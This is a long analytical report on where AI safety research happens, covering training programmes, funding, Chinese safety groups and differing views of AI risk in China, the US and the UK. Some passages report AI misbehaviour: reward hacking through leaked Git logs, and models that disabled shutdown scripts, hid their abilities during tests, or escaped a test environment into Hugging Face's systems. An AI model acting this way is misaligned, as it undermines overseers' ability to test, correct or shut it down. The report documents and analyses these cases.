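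Other courses reach more people in less depth. BlueDot Impact, based in London, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and its online course *Technical AI Safety* has discussion groups across time zones. ML4Good runs week-long camps for about 20 people in several countries, all in English, according to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*. Some teaching material comes from outside the two main countries. CeSIA, a French safety centre, publishes a textbook that courses in Hungary, India and Latin America have used. One round of AI Safety Collab, an eight-week programme that also used the textbook, had 236 participants from more than 30 countries.

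Much alignment writing first appears in English, as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone with an internet connection can read it, so a student in Buenos Aires can work on the same problem as one in Berkeley. The programmes also recruit online. Scriven explains that ARENA advertises through fairly narrow channels, such as established AI safety mailing lists and job boards, to reach people who already know something about the subject. Its latest participants came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, but they had probably read many of the same arguments before they met.

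In the largest group of MATS projects, senior researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations present ideas in the first week, and fellows pick from them or propose their own. The person who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor and sets its key milestones. This is a sensible way to teach research in twelve weeks, but fellows who go home afterwards are likely to take their mentor's approach with them.

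It is unclear how many go home. The MATS alumni survey sorts employers by type, not by country, and ARENA's report doesn't list where its participants took jobs. MATS does let fellows do their six- to twelve-month extensions remotely. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Resolution, gave up a tenured post to work on singular learning theory for alignment. Resolution has staff in Melbourne, so it could carry methods between the Bay Area and Australia in either direction.

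Grants also spread methods, because funders choose which problems to fund. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The successful projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which does not name the countries or break down the funding by country. Of the three projects that UK AISI describes in its announcement, one belongs to LawZero, the Canadian non-profit of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other two are at American universities.

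UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions, and applicants had to address one of them. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants revise their plans and budgets. Foreign grantees therefore work on questions set by a British institute, with funding partly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

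The fund did bring in new methods, though, by recruiting from other disciplines. One project uses the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Another tries to make the results of training more predictable with an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. These projects are at Yale, MIT and Stanford, all in the United States, which already dominates the field.

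UK AISI had planned a second funding round for summer 2026. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It didn't give a reason, but the departure of people who ran the fund may have contributed. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* has since offered a smaller sum, about $10 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, including by training more people there.

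### Western safety essays in China

Translation matters more in China, where groups face limits on foreign funding. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study of 61 mainland Chinese sources, from news articles to discussion threads, on four American essays about very powerful AI. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, collected the sources. The essays *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, the latter by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each inspired more than 20 sources and probably reached over a million readers. *Situational Awareness* inspired 13 and *Superintelligence Strategy* six, with readerships in the hundreds of thousands.

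The main technology and financial outlets covered all four essays, and the most detailed summaries came from specialist AI accounts on WeChat with millions of followers. About 85 percent of the sources took no position on what they summarised. AI Frontiers calls the coverage sympathetic, but that figure does not fully support the description, because a neutral summary shows that an editor expected readers to be interested, not that anyone agreed.

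Editors often removed political content. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The figure was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. The financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translator replaced the party's name with "large state entities", and one summary of *AI 2027* left out every event involving China.

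AI Frontiers attributes most of the cuts to individual writers and editors, because the originals are freely available in China and some outlets did discuss the sensitive passages. Self-censorship is one likely motive. Another is that readers of technology news care more about technology than about geopolitics.

Chinese readers of the edited versions still see the argument that people might lose control of advanced AI, but often without the American authors' view of who the adversary is. An author who fears a Chinese lead may accept risks that a reader of the edited text sees no reason to take. The study provides much less evidence about how methods spread, because the essays contain forecasts and policy proposals rather than experiments that a laboratory could copy, and most of the people who read about them on WeChat don't do safety research. Chinese researchers are more likely to pick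 up techniques from English-language papers, which the study didn't cover.

### The case for more hubs

Supporters of new hubs point first to people who can't move. A forty-year-old engineer with a family in Seattle or Denver may want to work on AI safety but be less able than a recent graduate to move to Berkeley. A local shared office would give such people colleagues and perhaps an employer, and would make it easier to start new organisations locally. Supporters also argue that too much concentration encourages groupthink. In their view, British and Bay Area researchers already have different priorities, and both groups benefit from the disagreement. That may be right, but it is an impression they haven't tested with measurements.

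Opponents reply that a scattered field would lose much of what makes the hubs productive. Experienced mentors are scarce, and a new office takes up the time of people who could be doing research or training others. It also needs enough local researchers to fill it, and they may not come until it exists. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn alone what they covered in five. This is limited evidence for teaching in person, because the participants had chosen to attend in person and nobody compared them with a similar group taught remotely.

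The loss would also depend on the method. Participants estimated that learning a week's material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, 2.4 for interpretability and 1.3 for evaluations. If they are right, evaluations are the easiest of the three to take up far from the mentors. Inspect is also free, so a new group with little senior help has good reason to start with evaluations.

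Limited model access would hinder some kinds of work more than others. A new hub in Warsaw or Nairobi would struggle to test models before release, since even UK AISI can lose that access for weeks. Its researchers could still study open-weight models if they had enough computing power, and they could do mathematical theory without models or much computing power. A distant group probably has the best chance of developing its own approach in these two areas.

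Alignment research could become less concentrated by country without gaining new methods, because most of the existing channels for recruiting and training researchers pass on methods already used in the United States and United Kingdom. For example, a foundation might open an office in Warsaw, advertise on the usual forums, teach the ARENA curriculum and run its tests in Inspect. Its best people might spend a summer in Berkeley and return with a project that their mentor proposed. The next affiliation count would include another thirty researchers in Poland, even if none of them had developed a new method.

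## Who does frontier-safety research in China and how much they publish

Chinese safety research has grown mostly without the donors, fellowships and non-profits that built the field in Berkeley and London. Professors run most of the research groups, and state-backed laboratories and companies run the others. Concordia AI, which has reported on the Chinese field every year since 2023, now counts 28 groups.

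### How Concordia AI counts papers and groups

The first report came out in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other guests. Concordia AI announced it in English on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers the twelve months to June. Readers can explore its database of papers and groups on a companion website, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast that Nathan Labenz recorded after two weeks in the country.

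*The State of AI Safety in China* explains how Concordia AI, which limits its database to papers on frontier models, uses the order of authors' names to decide which research groups to list. Senior researchers in computer science usually come last, so Concordia AI treats the last two or three names on a paper as "anchor" authors, who probably guided the work. In the 2024 report, it called a group "key" if at least one member had been an anchor author of three or more frontier safety papers in about a year.

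This rule favours groups with one very active professor. A department where three professors each supervise two papers doesn't qualify, although it publishes twice as much as a group whose only professor supervises three. The threshold was new in 2024, when the list shrank from 13 groups to 11. Concordia AI removed five groups for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua University that had the same leader, and added four.

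If Concordia AI still requires three papers, some of the 17 additional groups may have existed in 2024 but published too little to qualify. A fixed threshold gets easier to reach as a field grows. The monthly averages in the 2024 report imply about 130 papers over thirteen months, and the 2026 edition should cover more than 400 unless output fell below its June 2025 level.

Concordia AI also has a stake in the field it measures, because it promotes cooperation between China and other countries on AI risk, and a growing Chinese field strengthens the case for cooperation. It briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced*). It has also written a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the groups it counts. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes Concordia AI as a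 well-connected group that amplifies China's promises about safety, and urges readers to compare those promises with what they can observe.

That criticism applies less to the paper counts, because readers can look through the database themselves. Concordia AI also publishes results that reflect badly on Chinese companies. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor compares the capability and safety of 47 models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do better on safety than the Chinese ones. The counts are probably a fair guide to the field's growth, though Concordia AI's more hopeful readings of them deserve some caution.

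### From 15 papers a month to 57

Monthly output has risen more than ninefold in under three years. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which summarises the latest report.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
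| The six months before May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | EconoTimes |

April doesn't seem to have been unusual. A single month can be misleading because researchers often post papers around conference deadlines, but Cognitive Revolution puts output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

Researchers in every field are publishing more, partly because AI makes papers quicker to write. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. At that rate, Chinese frontier safety research would have grown from 15 papers a month in early 2024 to about 30, but the actual figure is almost twice that. The comparison makes the Chinese growth look a little more unusual than it is,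 because arXiv covers subjects from astronomy to economics, and AI research has probably grown faster than most of them.

Output grew by about 90 percent a year between early 2024 and June 2025, and has grown by about 75 percent a year since then. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since two fewer papers in June 2025 would make the rates equal. Both rates are well above arXiv's growth of about 41 percent a year.

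Some of the increase may come from researchers switching to larger models. Concordia AI's dataset leaves out work on small models, so it would not have included a professor who tested image classifiers for hidden weaknesses in 2022. The same professor could enter the dataset by testing chatbots for similar weaknesses in much the same way. Concordia AI noted in 2024 that interpretability made up a small share of the papers partly because much of that work used smaller models.

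Frontier safety is still a small part of Chinese safety research. ETO's data suggest that authors in China contributed to about 2,100 articles on AI safety, broadly defined, in 2024. Concordia AI's monthly figures for early 2024 and mid-2025 work out to between 180 and 430 frontier-safety papers a year, or 9 to 20 percent of ETO's total. These percentages are rough because the two datasets use different sources.

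The comparison with American and British output is even less certain. On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. At the low end, China publishes about as many, while at 300 a month it publishes about a fifth as many. Either way, China's share of the papers looks much larger than its 2 percent share of the staff in McAleese's headcount.

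These totals don't measure quality. A set of test questions that nobody uses adds as much to the count as a training method that every company adopts. A professor can also spread one result over several papers, and arXiv's moderators report seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

In 2024, Concordia AI used honours as a rough measure of quality. Six of the 11 key groups had an anchor author with a best-paper award or nomination from a leading machine learning conference. Seven had an anchor author in the top 2 percent of their field by citations, and eight met at least one of the two criteria. These honours show that established scientists had taken up safety research, but not that their safety papers were good, because a researcher could have earned them years earlier for work on translation or image recognition. Concordia AI calls the measures incomplete and lagging.

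Influence is even harder to measure by counting papers. Useful evidence would include how often safety researchers in other countries build on Chinese results, and whether those results have changed how Chinese companies train or release models. A safety team might also have a large effect on its company's products without publishing anything.

### Universities, state laboratories and a national association

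Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. The 2024 list included at least two groups each at Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and most of the groups listed were in Beijing or Shanghai. China therefore has its own hubs, and a researcher in Chengdu or Xi'an may have as much trouble finding colleagues as one in Denver.

Tsinghua also launched an AI safety hub at its College of AI in July 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution. Speakers at the launch wanted it to match Constellation, a shared workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI. They counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide, and planned to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. One founding board member is a European professor who is moving there. Labenz searched for English-language coverage of the launch and found none, so the hub could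 easily be missing from lists like McAleese's.

The most prominent institution outside the universities is Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored about one in ten of the papers Concordia AI counted, or five or six of the 57 in April 2026 if that month was typical. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes the lab as government-backed and says it mainly supports the Chinese AI industry and works on technical breakthroughs. Safety isn't the lab's stated focus, but it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models that includes some safety tests.

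The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs an AI safety working group at TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for members to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. The vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. If the group writes a technique into a standard, it could affect many more companies than a well-cited paper would, though the technique may have to suit officials who think mainly about security.

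The Beijing and Shanghai city governments each founded a safety laboratory in 2024. Beijing's was set up in September under Yi Zeng, who led the *Global Index for AI Safety*. Shanghai's was created in July and is separate from Shanghai AI Lab, but at the end of the year Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported no further news of its activities. The same review counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. At least three government-backed institutions had published tests that covered frontier risks.

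The closest Chinese counterpart to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Britain and the United States launched the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Leading Chinese institutions launched the association 15 months later at the Paris summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Singer, Elmgren and Guest call the association's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), though they expect it to face substantial domestic challenges.

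The association can bring researchers, officials and companies together, and it gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the same conference, companies renewed safety commitments under the association's name. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, had signed the original version in December 2024 through an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the commitments closely resemble those that developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul.

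The commitments are voluntary, and DeepSeek was missing from the second round. UK AISI can't force companies to cooperate either, but it has its own staff and budget for testing models. The Chinese association is a coalition of existing institutions, and its members publish under their own names. It may also have less influence over companies than the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body that leads the industry alliance. IAPS thinks this role probably gives the academy considerable influence over the industry.

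### Safety work inside companies

At most eight of the 28 key groups are companies. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community in China and teach courses that employees of these companies often attend. But their estimate is a rough guess, and they have a reason to stress how small the companies' safety teams are, because their post seeks partners and donations for a plan to place their own staff alongside those teams.

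Nine companies with five to ten people each would have 45 to 90 in total. McAleese lists 40 at Anthropic alone, although the two estimates may not count the same jobs. Based on conversations with employees, CMLKevin and Sun say that project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable. Many people at these companies also think the drawbacks of slowing development would be too great.

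One result is that companies fail to check the exercises they use in reinforcement learning. A company might train a coding agent by giving it thousands of faulty programs and rewarding it when the repaired version passes a test. If an exercise is badly made, the agent can earn the reward without doing the repair, which is called reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun report that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through Git logs, which record earlier changes to software. An agent that finds the correct repair in a log can copy it. Chinese companies also buy exercises from outside vendors, so several companies' models could learn the same reward hack from one vendor's faulty exercise.

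Chinese companies publish few results from their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 models, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. Another 13 had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and it found no safety disclosure for the other 813.

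The SemiAnalysis figure covers only published results, and a company may test a model and keep the results private. It also gives a minor release the same weight as a company's best model, and goes back to 2021, when chatbots were much less capable. On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz discusses a count in which five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. The two findings are compatible, because a company that publishes results for one leading model and releases 95 others without them counts as a publisher in the company count but has a rate of about 1 percent by SemiAnalysis's measure. The SemiAnalysis figure is more useful to someone choosing a model, who will usually find no published safety results for it.

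Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published the risk frameworks they had promised. Another possible reason, according to Labenz, is that they see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own framework might appear to be overstepping. If so, counting published documents underestimates how much safety work Chinese companies do, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

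Several companies did more in the second half of 2026. In August, Zhipu gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find weaknesses in software. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu planned to release the model's parameters after two weeks of safety evaluation with the partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work. Two weeks give defenders some time to repair their software, but Zhipu can't control who uses the parameters once they are public.

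In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking in agents, and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. These changes support that view, though some also serve commercial aims. An agent that cheats on coding tasks is a worse product, so DeepSeek would have a reason to fix the problem even if it had no interest in wider risks.

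### Money for independent researchers

Researchers outside universities, companies and state laboratories have few sources of funding. In an October 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". He blamed limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time jobs. EconoTimes notes that the available figures don't show how much independent groups receive, so Corvino's description is hard to check.

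China has large donors. *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, estimates that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received money and goods worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan of this, or about $2 billion, but the estimate has no separate figure for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's grant of up to $160 million to Resolution equals about 8 percent of that research total.

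Companies gave 77 percent of the total and individuals 22 percent. This may matter because the field began in the United States with a few wealthy people. On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz argues that American researchers with an odd idea could persuade one rich patron and pursue it for a decade, while researchers doing similar work in China have to consider their university careers. A corporate donor is probably less likely than a rich individual to support such a project, especially if it might lead to criticism of the company's products.

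Foreign donors face legal limits as well. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit can't work in China, or pay others to work there on its behalf, unless it registers a representative office or files each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately.

Established institutions can meet these rules more easily. A university has a finance office and can act as the partner for one of its professors. The students who started MATS would have had more trouble in Beijing, because they would first have needed a Chinese organisation to take responsibility for the money. China also amended its Charity Law in 2023 to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, which could make some donors wary of politically sensitive research.

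Independent groups can instead sell their services, and Corvino argues that commercial safety providers depend on finding paying customers. The plan that CMLKevin and Sun propose would suit such a market, because broken training exercises make a company's models worse. A company has less reason to pay for mathematical theory with no immediate use, or for a study that might lead it to delay a launch. Chinese researchers who want to do such work will usually need a university post and a subject on which their students can publish before graduating.

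## How assumptions about AI risk differ between China and the US and UK

The universities, ministries and companies that employ Chinese safety researchers influence which dangers those researchers study. People in China, the United States and the United Kingdom make different assumptions about what "safety" covers, how likely people are to lose control of AI, whether a government could switch off a dangerous system, and whether publishing a model's parameters makes the world safer. Disagreements within each country are often as sharp as those between countries.

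### What counts as safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official can treat a chatbot's mistakes, a hacked power station and a political rumour as one subject. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 released in September, includes false answers, illegal content, models that refuse instructions, and the loss of foreign chips through export controls among its *anquan* risks. Few American or British safety researchers would count losing access to chips as a safety risk. The framework isn't binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to a Chinese law professor in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

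Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put political dangers first in a September essay on AI. Chen warned that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese technology, but Chen did not call for slower development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) concludes that Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the main Chinese argument is about control versus speed. Lee also asks who would exercise the "human control" of AI that Xi Jinping calls for.

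Other Chinese officials use the word much as a researcher in London would. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes a September report on frontier risks linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The report covers attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends testing models before release. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an article on what the West has misunderstood about Chinese AI safety, Sacks (2026) writes that a reader could mistake the report for an American or European memo.

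English speakers don't fully separate safety from security either. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American counterpart has also dropped "safety" from its name. The main difference is that *anquan* can include the security of the ruling party, which few people in Britain or the United States would count as AI safety.

Ordinary people in China have pressed for protection from harms more familiar than superintelligence or threats to political security. Sacks reports that taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and that courts have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI.

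### How likely people are to lose control

Several people at Anthropic consider loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, a danger this decade. In September 2026, three of its researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade, though they did not call the threat imminent. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the story in a report that appears in English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development. President Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. The American government and one of its country's leading AI companies disagree about the danger at least as much as the American and Chinese governments do. The British government has put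 public money into reducing the risk through the Alignment Project.

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024. In the first version of its framework, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In the second version, in September 2025, TC260 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

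Two months later, the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, CAICT ranked dangers by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It judged loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, and ranked it below data leaks from customer-service chatbots, which are less severe but already happen. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Someone who accepted all of CAICT's estimates could rank loss of control first by giving severity more weight. CAICT and Anthropic's researchers therefore disagree about how much weight to give severity, as well as about how likely loss of control is.

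By September 2026, TC260 was citing industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of others that hid their abilities once they detected a test. It also mentioned models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. This matches a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. TC260 added that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed their control.

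In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for slower development, and it may express only the journal's view. It is good evidence that people inside the Party can now make this argument openly, but weaker evidence that policy will change.

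| Date | Chinese official or body | Position on loss of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260, version 1.0 | Cannot be ruled out in future | The Straits Times |
| September 2025 | TC260, version 2.0 | Could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | The Straits Times |
| November 2025 | CAICT | Very severe, unlikely soon, medium-to-low priority | *AI Safety in China* |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI must always remain under human control | The Straits Times |
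| September 2026 | TC260, version 3.0 | Some models already resist shutdown | TC260 |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Could threaten human survival | jacquesthibs |

Even so, the subject gets uneven attention. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi posed four "questions of the era", beginning with how people should live with machines that think. Two academics discussed the questions in *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a November article in Guangming Daily on closing the digital divide. They wrote mainly about helping poorer countries use AI and mentioned loss of control only in passing.

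Chinese company leaders are divided as well. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that worry Americans, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). A paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully.

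Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most observers believe. But he says they see themselves as fast followers that can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security (quoted in Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). If he is right, these companies may have high ambitions and agree with the Americans about the danger, yet still contribute few ideas of their own to safety research.

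Some Chinese scientists discussed the risks of advanced AI long before officials did. In 2015, Huang Tiejun wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain and improve themselves repeatedly, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In February 2026, Yi Zeng argued in an interview in Jin (2026), *Superintelligence development*, that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Many Americans expect software that rapidly improves itself. Someone who expects AGI to emerge slowly through robots has more reason to study robot accidents and less reason to prepare for a sudden loss of control inside a data centre.

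Evidence about the Chinese public's views is mostly impressionistic. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. Thorbecke points to the brief craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent, as a sign that people without technical training are willing to try such tools. But people who use these tools may still worry about where the technology is going.

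### Whether a state could switch it off

The same New York Times article suggests that Beijing could simply shut down a rogue AI, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. This fits CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The state broadcaster CNR expressed a similar view in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new framework, which promised that people would be able to find, locate and deal with problems. Guidelines from May 2026 require agent developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

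The confidence has some basis, because the Chinese state has strong control over domestic companies and networks. But the government may lack clear legal authority over AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in 2025 that the State Council, China's cabinet, should get explicit power to suspend the development or use of systems that endanger human survival. Zhou called this power a "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on it to prevent abuse. Zhou also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

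A shutdown order also has technical limits, because officials must notice the danger in time and the system must be running on machines they can reach. Both conditions could fail in TC260's own examples, since a model that hides its abilities delays discovery and one that enters another company's computers may leave copies or damage behind. TC260 says such behaviour raises new problems for people's ability to interrupt AI.

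A 2025 report by a committee of the World Internet Conference also assumed that one country's power would not be enough. Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led it, with about 40 contributors from China and elsewhere. They proposed cross-border early warning and emergency rules under which countries could suspend dangerous experiments or stop using a model. The conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI, so experts seem to have pushed the idea further than political leaders had.

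The US export-control order against Mythos and Fable shows that Washington, too, can stop a cooperative company from offering a model on its own servers, but it is little evidence of whether officials could stop a system that resists. Many alignment researchers worry about such a system, while the confidence reported from Beijing is mostly about the state's power over companies and networks. Officials who believe they can shut a model down will probably fund monitoring and emergency drills, while those who doubt it have more reason to fund research on whether a model is hiding something.

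### Open weights: danger or protection

Chinese companies are more committed to open-weight models than OpenAI or Anthropic are. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), an essay on AI and world order, notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the parameters of their leading models. Zhou presents this as a challenge to American firms that make excess profits by keeping their models closed. European countries can use Chinese models to depend less on a single American supplier. In this version of the argument, the dangerous concentration of power is foreign control over a technology everyone needs, which helps explain why TC260 lists supply cut-offs among its risks.

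Open models can also help defenders. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because restricted American models were less useful for the work. Chen Yixin sees closed models as the danger, and has warned that Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity threaten Chinese infrastructure.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that open models support research and widen access, but stresses that nobody can contain them after release. Sheehan and Singer (2025) studied the second framework in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* and found that Chinese standards experts share this worry. TC260's latest version criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules, and open models because users can strip the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy.

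Beijing's position on openness isn't settled. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. About ten days later, Xi praised openness at the World AI Conference. American companies also disagree about openness. Meta published an open-weight version of its strongest model in August, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their most capable systems.

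How a company releases its model affects research more directly than the other three assumptions. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and block the user. Moonshot can't monitor or block someone who has downloaded Kimi K3, and Meta has the same problem with its open model. Their researchers need safeguards that are hard to remove, such as filtered training data. This difference between research programmes depends on how a company releases its models, and only partly on where the company is based.

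### The charge of fearmongering

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Global Times, one of the critics, had reported the Anthropic researchers' warning days earlier. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

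The charge is that Americans exaggerate the danger and want to keep their lead. Chinese officials can't make the first claim without qualification, because TC260 published its own warning about loss of control in the same month. The second claim is easier to defend, because Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* names the Communist Party as a threat, and Trump said after Xi's September visit that the United States still intended to outpace China. Even an official who takes loss of control seriously could reasonably suspect that a pause on American terms would leave the United States ahead.

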